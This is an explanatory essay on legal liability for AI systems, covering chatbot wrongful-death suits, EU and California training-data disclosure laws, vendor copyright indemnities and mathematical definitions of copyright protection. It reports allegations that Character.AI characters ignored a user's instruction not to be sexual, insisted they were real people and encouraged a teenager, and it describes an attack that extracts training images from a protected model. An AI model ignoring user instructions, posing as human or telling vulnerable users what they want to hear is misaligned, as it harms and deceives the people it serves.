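When Garcia's side tested the app, one tester created a character and specified that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual with them. After a few exchanges, the character kissed the tester. Garcia argued that this happened because training data influences a model more than a user's instructions do. If that is right, people who create characters may also be unknowing users. They can't inspect the training data, and the app doesn't let them read other people's conversations with their characters.

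The test shows that the model ignored an instruction, but not why. Garcia's evidence about the training data was also indirect. The press articles she cited concerned a collection of pirated books, the LAION image dataset and data gathering by large technology companies. None of them shows what data Character Technologies used. She asked the court to order the company to disclose how it had collected and used children's data, and to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

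She did argue that clear guidelines for training data could make outputs much less toxic. But her two lists of safer designs don't mention the data. They include measures such as age limits, parental controls, and chatbots that avoid the word "I" and don't pretend to be typing.

### The app and the conversation

In her May *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on Garcia's amended complaint. Taking Garcia's allegations as true, she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at Garcia.

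The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. A mother who blamed a video game for her son's killing lost a product claim for that reason. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where it allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit someone.

Judge Conway drew the same distinction. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the failure to check ages, the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and human mannerisms such as "uhm". She reasoned that conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that they were possible only because of the design defects.

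This is convincing for age checks, which might have kept Sewell off the app, but less so for a chatbot's "uhm". Training data is hard to place on either side of Judge Conway's line, because choosing it is a design decision but its effects reach the user as words. She did not have to place it, and her reasoning about defects does not use the "garbage in" argument, so the ruling gives little support to the idea that bad training data is itself a product defect.

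Design and data are hard to separate, though. LaMDA, the model the founders developed at Google, learned from human dialogue and stories. A model trained on such dialogue may claim to be a person because the speakers were people. In that case, some of what Garcia called deliberate design came from the data, and the company's mistake was failing to correct it.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model were expressive. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued that the words were not expressive because a model generates text by applying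 statistical methods to training data, without human intent.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory. The free-speech group has a point, since readers can learn from a text no matter who or what wrote it. If chatbot output were not speech, a government might be free to stop chatbots from criticising it. But even a ruling that the output was speech would not necessarily have protected Character Technologies from claims over its missing age checks.

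### What the parents did not know

A failure-to-warn claim depends more directly on unequal knowledge than any other tort claim does. The maker must warn users of dangers that it knows or should know about and they do not. A claimant who already knew of the danger loses, because a warning would have added nothing to what they knew. In a copyright case, the bakery's owner could use her ignorance only to reduce the damages she owed, but here the claimant's ignorance helps make the maker liable.

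Garcia alleged that only the defendants knew how dangerous the app was. Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Its employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Parents saw an app-store rating of 12 and over for Character.AI. The rating rose to 17 and over a few months after Sewell's death.

Most of this knowledge came from safety research, not from inspecting training data. The company could also learn from conversations on its own servers, where Sewell had mentioned his age. A warning that the app generated sexual conversations with users who said they were children would have been more useful to a parent than a list of datasets.

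The defendants also denied owing Sewell any duty of care in negligence. A hospital has such a duty towards a patient in its custody, but Character Technologies never had custody of Sewell. Judge Conway relied on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app, which was enough for this claim to proceed.

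The main weakness of a duty to warn is that warnings are easy to add and people ignore them. Under the Florida rule that Judge Conway applied, a claimant who did not read a product's warning cannot argue that its inadequacy caused the injury. A company can therefore gain legal protection from a warning that hardly anyone reads. Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters were not real, but Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Such contradictions would make the notice of little use. Judge Conway also let a claim for deceptive trade practices proceed, partly because of what the characters said about themselves.

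The defendants wanted Garcia to show that she usually read warnings or monitored Sewell's use of technology. The judge knew of no rule that required this in a complaint. Garcia said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. That was enough for the complaint, though she would have had to prove it at trial.

According to the Kentucky Attorney General, Character.AI later announced that it would remove open-ended chats for users under 18 starting 24 November 2025. This change to the product protects a child whose parents never read a warning, provided the app can tell that the user is a child.

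### The founders and Google

Judge Conway first had to decide whether a Florida court had power over the founders, neither of whom lived in the state, so she did not decide whether they were at fault. Garcia argued that the company was their "alter ego", formed to get round Google's safety rules. Florida law requires proof that the owners dominated the company, used it for an improper purpose and caused harm by doing so. The founders had filed no evidence against this theory because, they said, they had not noticed it in the complaint, which never used the term "alter ego". The judge gave Garcia time to gather evidence and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days.

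Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia replied that Google had supplied a component. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in integrating the part into the product and the integration made the product defective and harmful. Just collaborating on a design is not enough, as an earlier case about seats in Saturn cars showed.

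Judge Conway held that Character Technologies' use of technology Google had made public would not make Google a component supplier. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The judge found these allegations sufficient at that stage. The argument about AI technology is stronger than the one about chips and cloud services, because supplying something a product needs, such as electricity, does not by itself make the supplier responsible for the product's defects.

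The theory could matter to any developer that licenses a model to a separate deployer, as the AI company behind the bakery's fox did. If a chatbot built on such a model injured somebody, the developer could not avoid a product claim just because another company had sold the app. Product liability would not help the fox's copyright owner, because the fox injured nobody.

Garcia's other claim against Google, for aiding and abetting, required that Google actually knew Character Technologies was doing something wrong. Being careless or even reckless in not knowing was not enough. A bank that overlooks suspicious transactions does not have actual knowledge of a customer's fraud, but a court had found that a bank might have it when its own investigators had examined the customer's accounts. Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, the model she said Character.AI was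 based on. Judge Conway held that this went further than ignoring warning signs and that actual knowledge could be inferred from it.

Google objected that nobody can aid a strict-liability wrong, because a manufacturer can be liable without knowing about the defect. The judge replied that a helper may still know about the defect. She also distinguished the case from *Taamneh*, in which Twitter's services were open to everyone, because Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs.

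The inference about knowledge was generous, because knowing in 2021 that LaMDA was risky is different from knowing what another company later built and offered to children. MLex (2025) reported that Garcia added detail to these claims in July.

Google's safety research, like Anthropic's guardrails, had become evidence against the company that produced it. A duty to warn gives a maker less reason to remain ignorant, because it also covers dangers the maker should have discovered.

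Training data came up again in a claim that Google had profited unfairly from Sewell. The judge said that getting models trained on users' conversations would be too indirect a benefit to support the claim. But she thought receiving Sewell's own data might be direct enough, so that part of the claim survived.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thinks the heartbreaking facts and the novelty of the technology "flummoxed" the judge. He considers the encouragement Sewell received inherent in current generative AI, because models tend to generate what people want to hear. That makes a safer design harder to identify, but it strengthens the case for a warning if developers know about the tendency and parents don't.

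### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not immediately available, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

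The settlement leaves no precedent on whether the app was defective or whether a warning would have saved Sewell. Judge Conway had decided only that the allegations, if true, could support the claims. Character Technologies maintained that its chatbot had discouraged Sewell from suicide, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025), but no jury weighed the conversations. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning either. She refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

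Other judges don't have to follow her ruling, but they may find it persuasive. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as an extension of earlier social media decisions, in which courts also looked at a platform's design instead of asking whether software in general can be a product.

### Raine and other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). As with Midjourney's moderation, the existing filter may be evidence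 that the company could have built another. The comparison is imperfect, because a system can recognise a song lyric more easily than it can judge a teenager's state of mind. OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025).

In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped Raine with other California cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports twelve cases in the group. His order was procedural and decided nothing about OpenAI's liability.

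Many of the people in these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court filing that discusses eight of the cases, only two of which involve minors. Garcia could argue that a warning would have led her to keep her son off the app, but the family of a 48-year-old will have to argue that a warning would have changed his own behaviour.

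The case of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, includes a claim that OpenAI failed to warn users about "known or knowable" dangers of psychological dependency, according to McGuireWoods. His family also alleges that OpenAI had extensive data about his suicidal thoughts. If so, the most important information was in his own conversations, and a warning to all users would have been a poor substitute for responding to him.

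The federal case *Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly and failed to warn of its risks. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case in favour of a state suit over the mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on which court should hear the claims. The two deaths raise different problems for a duty to warn, because a warning on Soelberg's screen might have reached him but would not have reached his mother.

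Whether a chatbot is a product also remains in dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A month earlier it argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The gunman knew his own plans, so warning him about ChatGPT would have been pointless. The claimants will need to show that his conversations with ChatGPT gave OpenAI reason to act or to alert someone else.

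## Laws that require disclosure: the EU product liability directive and training-data summaries

A new European Union product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly covers software. It will soon make it much harder to argue in the EU that ChatGPT is not a product, as OpenAI is still doing in Florida. The law also helps injured people obtain a company's internal evidence and reduces what they have to prove when the technology is too complex. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. The new rules won't apply to a chatbot already on the market by then unless its maker substantially modifies it, which can happen through an update.

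The directive helps only people who are already suing. The EU's AI Act and a California law, AB 2013, require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### Software as a product

Under the directive, software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. This includes AI systems, and their developers count as manufacturers, according to the recitals, which set out the reasons for the law. The directive applies even if users don't pay, as long as the company supplies the software commercially. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

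A deployer that puts its own name on a product presents itself as the manufacturer, so it can also be liable, even if someone else trained the model. If a defective model makes an app defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the app company or the model's developer, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other.

The recitals also state that information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover the content of an e-book. A chatbot's bad advice could be treated either as information or as the result of a defect in the software. The claimant can argue that the advice did not exist until the software ran, and that, under the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The company can reply that a false sentence is information whatever produced it. Judge Conway faced much the same difficulty in *Garcia* when she separated defects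 in the app from the ideas in its conversations.

### A claim over a poisonous mushroom

Suppose a woman in Lyon photographs a mushroom and asks an app what it is. The app's owner runs a model licensed from an AI company. The app names an edible species and suggests a recipe, but the mushroom is a death cap. She eats it and survives with a damaged liver. She suspects that someone mislabelled the training photographs, but she can't look at them.

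If the court accepts the app as a product, the claimant has to prove her injury, a defect and a causal link. The injury is easy to prove. The app is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A notice that answers may be wrong would not prevent a finding of defect, because under the directive's recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This is stricter than the Florida rule in *Garcia*, under which a claimant who never read a warning cannot blame the injury on its wording.

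She must then show that her claim is plausible, perhaps with a screenshot, her medical records and an expert's identification of the leftovers. If she does, the court must require the companies to disclose the relevant evidence they have. Disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, so she could reasonably ask for the training pictures labelled as the edible species and any tests of the app on poisonous ones, but not for the whole dataset. The developer may have to compile a new document from its records and present it in a form she can understand. If the records contain trade secrets, the court can limit who sees them.

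Five presumptions may then help her.

| What the court has to find | What it then presumes | How it might apply to the mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The developer withholds its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The app keeps no logs, although a safety law requires them |
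| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Defect | Arguable, since the directive's example is an exploding glass bottle |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | Poisoning follows a false "edible" |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can trace the answer to particular photographs |

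The last presumption was written with technology like this in mind. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity, and a claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. She still has to show that a defect is likely. She could do that without seeing any training data, by giving the app more pictures of death caps and recording how often it calls them edible.

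The first presumption may not apply to a developer that kept no records of its photographs, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The woman would then probably have to rely on the last presumption. The second presumption is also weaker for some AI systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, and a company cannot breach obligations that don't apply yet.

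The companies can rebut any of these presumptions or raise a defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a developer can't avoid liability by not looking for defects. This defence would not cover mislabelled photographs, since a mushroom expert could have spotted them. The developer has a better defence if the fault lies in the app's design, for example if the app crops each photograph so tightly that the gills disappear. The court may reduce the woman's compensation if she was careless, but the companies can't use their terms of service to limit it.

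The drafters justified these rules in the recitals by noting that claimants are often at a significant disadvantage in access to information about how a product was made and how it works. The directive leaves this imbalance in place until someone sues, and then makes the better-informed party bear more of the consequences.

### Harms the directive excludes

The directive would not help the studio or the shop owner in the fox example. It compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. Injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health, so a case like *Garcia* or *Raine* could qualify. The studio could not claim because it is a company and the directive does not cover copyright infringement. The shop owner could not recover the cost of a thousand useless paper bags either.

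Damage to reputation is also missing from the list. Someone who became ill after a chatbot falsely accused them of a crime might claim for the illness, but not for the lost reputation. The recitals expressly exclude privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial loss, the last of which would rule out a claim like Jake Moffatt's over the air fares. People with these claims can still sue under other laws, but without the directive's help on evidence.

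The European Commission also proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It did so because, according to a Council of the EU document, victims normally have to prove that somebody did something wrong, and the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI make this difficult. The proposal would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for such claims, according to another Council document. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

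Those rules could have mattered for harms that national fault rules cover but the product directive leaves out. The baker whose flour supplier refused her credit after a chatbot falsely called her a fraud might have used them to find out what the developer knew about such errors. Without them, she depends on what her own country's procedure allows. The rules would have helped her less in the dispute over the fox, where she is being sued.

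### Training-data summaries in the EU

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The summary must cover every stage of training, according to Pinsent Masons, but providers need to describe some datasets only "in a general manner". A company that refines another firm's model needs to disclose only the data it used to do so, and can refer to the base model for the rest. Slaughter and May note that the template also requires less information about licensed data. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, calls the template "deliberately modest".

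The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes an exhaustive search that had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. AIAL, the research group behind that paper, had found 39 by the start of enforcement, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. A later count in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack one. It adds that the AI Office is reportedly investigating.

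AIAL graded 38 of the first 39 summaries using its own scoring method. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the group accused most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. Some of the vagueness also comes from the template, since a provider that describes a dataset in general terms may be doing all the template requires.

Copyright owners have the most to gain from better summaries, because they seldom know whether a developer used their work, and for most of them a published summary is the only routine source of information. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) cites a British survey in which 22% of artists said developers had trained AI on their work and 63% were unsure.

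### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022. The statute lists twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system also counts as a developer.

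*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that California's AB 2013 does not expressly require a list of individual works. OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's disclosure is similarly broad. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

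xAI sued to block California's AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The company argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and would take its property by making it publish trade secrets. It says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than political speech, and wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. A consumer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he wrote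 that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later, perhaps by showing that high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, so even a ruling for xAI would not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

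If California allows vaguer summaries, xAI can more easily call them useless to consumers. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful, but it would also strengthen xAI's complaint about trade secrets.

### What the shop owner could have read

If both laws had applied to the image model behind the bakery's fox, and the AI company had complied fully, the shop owner would have had to find out which model the design website used and then look up the summary on the AI company's site. She would probably have read that the company collected pictures from the public web and that some were copyrighted. That is true of many image models, so she would have learned nothing about her fox.

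A more detailed summary might not have helped the shop owner much. If it had named the studio's website as a source, she would have had no reason to notice, since she had never heard of the studio. A non-binding European Parliament resolution has called for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. The studio could search such a list quickly, but the shop owner had only a picture and no name to look up.

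She needed a tool to compare her picture with the training images, and neither law requires one. According to Kochetkov, none of the transparency rules he examined requires measuring a work's influence on a model's outputs. Even a picture search would have shown only that the fox resembled something in the data, but that would have been enough to stop her from printing the bags.

The studio can manage without the summaries because it can make much of its case by comparing the paper bag with its own drawings. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* explains that linking an output to one work among billions can be very difficult, but that fictional characters are the riskiest outputs because a recognisable depiction may be enough to infringe.

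### Users who could have read the summary

Published summaries could even hurt the shop owner. The studio's lawyer might show the judge the AI company's summary, with its admission about copyrighted pictures, and argue that she could have read it before she printed anything. In the United States, that argument would be relevant to whether she had reason to suspect infringement, and therefore to whether the court could reduce the damages to $200. In China, it would be relevant to whether she should have known of the earlier work, which may decide whether she infringed at all.

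California's defence of AB 2013 makes it a little easier for a company whose chatbot gave harmful advice to argue that the user had the means to judge its reliability. Judge Bernal accepted that the summaries help the public decide whether to use a model or "rely on information produced by" it. The Knight Institute, which supports the law, also expects transparency to help users make informed decisions (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

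The argument is weak against the shop owner, because a summary, like a general disclaimer, gives no reason to doubt one picture more than another. The Munich judges in the Google case and the tribunal in *Moffatt* also refused to excuse a company on the ground that the reader could have checked another page. But in *Walters*, OpenAI's general warnings counted in its favour, so a user's lawyer could not entirely dismiss the risk that the argument would succeed.

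The risk is greater for businesses that build products on other companies' models. A court may expect a design website to read a model's training-data summary before licensing the model. If the summary listed an image library that had publicly objected to AI training, the website would struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect a problem.

Better summaries would also increase the risk for ordinary users. If the AI company offered a free picture search of its training data, a judge could fairly expect a user to search it before printing a thousand bags. A list of titles would be riskier for the user, because a judge might assume that she could have searched it when in practice she could not. Legislators could avoid this by providing that a published summary does not count as notice to users. The product liability directive similarly prevents manufacturers from avoiding liability through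 warnings.

### Duties that stop at the developer

In October 2026, Kochetkov published an analysis of forty laws, court decisions and policy documents on copyright and AI training, issued between 2019 and June 2026. He divided them into 835 passages and classified each by themes such as transparency and the distribution of responsibility. Under these documents, developers bear the main responsibility, and some risk remains with the businesses and people who use their models. But Kochetkov found that "no enforcement mechanism in the corpus reaches deployers".

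The finding covers only rules about training data. He did not study liability for infringing outputs, for which courts have held deployers responsible, as in the Guangzhou Ultraman case. He also classified every passage himself, and no second person checked his judgement.

Within those limits, it describes the design website's position well. The British government's impact assessment, one of the documents he analysed, warns that small businesses have fewer resources to check whether the models they use comply with copyright law. The website, which may be such a business, has to rely on a summary written by the AI company, and the shop owner has to rely on the website.

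The European Parliament wants to extend transparency duties to deployers. In California, xAI asked whether AB 2013 already requires a company to publish a summary for a system it licenses from someone else. Judge Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not shown that it had any such system. If the law does require this, the licensee would need information that only the system's developer can supply, and would have to ask for it in the licence.

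Kochetkov proposes putting the duty on whoever holds the evidence. Developers would record each work they take in, the date, and their legal basis for using it. An independent auditor could inspect the record and report to a regulator, but the public would still see only a general summary. A regulator could then learn that the AI company had used the studio's drawings without permission, but the shop owner would still have no way to look up her fox.

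## Indemnities and Cohen's proposal to protect blameless users

The bakery's owner could worry less about where her fox came from if someone else had promised to pay the studio. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make such promises, called indemnities, to some of their customers. An indemnity doesn't change who infringed, so the studio could still sue her if she had one. The AI company would then handle her defence and pay any damages.

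These indemnities have many exclusions, and several depend on what the customer knew. The computer scientist Aloni Cohen has proposed a simpler rule, under which the company pays if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. The proposal builds on a mathematical definition of a user who is not to blame for a copy.

### Who gets an indemnity

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company covers claims that a customer's use or distribution of an output infringes a third party's intellectual property. The indemnity applies to businesses that use OpenAI's API and to subscribers to the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. It excludes ChatGPT Business, which falls outside the clause's definition of an enterprise customer, and test versions of all products. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement sets no upper limit on what the company will pay for covered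 claims.

Google offers its cloud customers two indemnities, which its executives Suggs and Venables (2023) announced in *Shared fate*. One covers claims that Google infringed by training its models on somebody's work. The other covers outputs, but only from services on a published list. The April version of that list includes the image model Imagen (Google Cloud, 2026). The customer must also pay, since a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* excludes free tiers and promotional credits.

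Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses against claims about both training data and outputs that arise from their "paid use" of its models. Anthropic has a separate contract for consumers. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, part of its product terms, includes a Customer Copyright Commitment to defend business customers against claims over outputs.

Under the terms of Microsoft's consumer Copilot, users must instead indemnify Microsoft (Microsoft, 2025). The company does not promise that responses won't infringe, and it makes users solely responsible for anything they publish. If the bakery's owner had made her fox with the consumer version and the studio had sued Microsoft over her bags, Microsoft could have asked her to pay its legal costs.

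Paying does not guarantee protection either. The bakery owner is a customer only of the design website, which is in turn the AI company's customer. An indemnity on OpenAI's terms would protect the website but not the bakery, unless the website had also promised to indemnify her.

### Conditions about knowledge, intent and control

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
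| Knowledge and intent | No cover if the customer knew or should have known that its use was likely to infringe | No cover if the customer or its users knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe | No cover if the customer meant to infringe, or used the output after the rightsholder complained | No cover if the customer knew or reasonably should have known that its use infringed |
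| Filters and safety tools | No cover if the customer disabled or evaded them | No cover if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or did not use them | The customer must use available tools, such as source citation | No separate condition |
| Trade mark claims over commercial use | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The first two rows closely resemble the tests for secondary liability, except that they apply to the customer. Since *Cox*, constructive knowledge ("should have known") no longer makes a provider contributorily liable in the United States, but a customer can still lose its indemnity because of it. Google's exclusion for intentional infringement resembles inducement, and its exclusion for use after a complaint resembles the notices in *Napster*. The filter conditions concern control, because a customer who switches off a filter removes the company's means of preventing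 the copy.

Even an innocent customer could have trouble with these conditions. Suppose the bakery's owner had bought her fox directly from the AI company, on terms like OpenAI's. The company could argue that a reverse image search would have warned her. If she had redrawn the scarf in the bakery's colours, it could argue that she had modified the output, which OpenAI and Anthropic exclude. Because a mascot works as a brand, the studio might also sue for trade mark infringement, which none of the four companies would cover.

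The website could also have to pay its own costs if the bakery is careless, because OpenAI's terms don't indemnify an API customer whose own users should have known about the infringement.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets further duties for businesses that build services on models Microsoft hosts. They must instruct the model to avoid infringement, test their service for copied material, address any significant copying they find, and keep a report. Text services must also run filters for protected material and for attempts to bypass the safeguards. Microsoft requires nothing extra for image models. Customers who claim indemnity must prove that they met every condition. Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, concluded that few customers would.

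The wording of Anthropic's indemnity could itself cause disputes, because it excludes claims that arise from the customer's "violations of law", which include copyright infringement. A court would probably reject a reading that left the indemnity with almost nothing to cover, but a customer might have to make that argument.

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, calls restrictions like these sensible but objects that applying them could take a complicated forensic investigation into how someone made the output, including the prompts and any other software they used. He wants a test that depends on the training data, not on the user's behaviour. To justify it, he first has to define the protection a model should offer.

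### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) made the first attempt at such a definition in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They modelled it on the usual proof of copying, which combines access with substantial similarity.

Suppose the AI company trained a second model without access to the fox. Vyas and colleagues call this a safe model. The real model is near access-free if, for every prompt, it is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output, where k is a number chosen to set the limit. If k is 5, the limit is 32 times, so if the safe model would draw the fox by coincidence once in a billion attempts, the real one could draw it at most 32 times in a billion. The same limit has to hold for every other copyrighted work, each compared with a model that had no access to it.

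They also proposed a way to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in half, trains one model on each half and combines the two. For each possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these probabilities up to total 100%. If the fox is in only one half, the model trained on the other half should almost never draw it, so the combined model should almost never draw it either.

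Cohen proves that the scaling can undo this protection. Suppose the first model has memorised the fox and always draws it for the prompt "friendly cartoon fox baker, striped scarf". The second model has never seen the fox and draws it once in a trillion attempts. The lower of the two probabilities is one in a trillion for the fox and zero for every other picture, because the first model never draws anything else. Scaling therefore raises the fox's probability to one. The combined model still satisfies the mathematical guarantee, because this method allows k to vary with the prompt. Here k is about 40, which permits a trillionfold increase.

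The proof uses an artificial model with a built-in lookup table, which returns a stored work whenever the prompt matches that work's ideas. Cohen also describes experimental evidence from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model with this kind of protection. When they used a picture's original caption as the prompt, a single attempt reproduced the picture 0.40% of the time. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%. The experiment does not settle how well the original protection method works, because the attackers knew which picture they wanted and their version of the method differed from the original in an important way. Cohen still considers it strong evidence of a weakness.

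Fixing k at a low number for every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a user can combine small leaks from many answers. For example, a safe model that answers only 0 or 1 would give each answer half the time. With k at 0.1, the real model could answer 1 about 53.6% of the time when the matching digit of its training data was a 1. A user who asks about each digit often enough can reconstruct the entire dataset.

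Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also objected that, legally, someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would probably have produced the same thing without access to it. Cohen agrees, and concludes that near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs rare.

Cohen calls a training method tainted if it lets users copy works they know nothing about. More exactly, one fixed procedure for using the resulting models must work for every possible dataset. Given only the unprotected ideas of any work in the dataset, the procedure must produce something substantially similar to a work in that dataset more than 99% of the time. A user who follows this procedure can't be to blame, since nobody could know the contents of every possible dataset in advance. The lookup table is tainted, yet models built with it can be near access-free, so Cohen holds that near access-freeness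 cannot count as copyright protection.

### Blameless users in a clean room

Cohen doesn't expect a model that never copies, because a user can always paste in a protected text and ask for it back. He wants to protect only blameless users. He argues that holding users strictly liable for copies made with AI can be unjust, and that it is also ineffective because punishment cannot deter copying that people cannot avoid.

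His definition is based on the clean room used in reverse engineering. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does, but not the original. Even if the new product resembles the original, the engineers created it independently.

For a model, the clean room is a hypothetical setting where the model is retrained without a particular copyrighted work, such as the fox, or anything derived from it, including adaptations and parodies. The same user then works with the retrained model in the same way. The user is β-blameless if the probability is at most β that the finished work is substantially similar to the removed work, or to a copyrighted work that the data never gave access to. This must hold whichever copyrighted work is removed and whatever the user knows.

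A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work when using the real model. Here β measures how careful the user is, and κ is the risk that remains. Cohen proves that a clean method cannot be tainted, as long as people can express the same ideas in many sufficiently different ways.

The bakery's owner would probably count as blameless. In the clean room, the model would never have seen the fox and would very likely have drawn her a different one. But the test counts accidental resemblance, which is more likely when the request is for a friendly fox baker in a striped scarf than when it is just for an animal. She would also have to be someone who would avoid copying the fox even if she had watched the series, because the definition covers anything a user might know. For example, Cohen says that a children's author who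 owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham* should still have some protection if she is careful.

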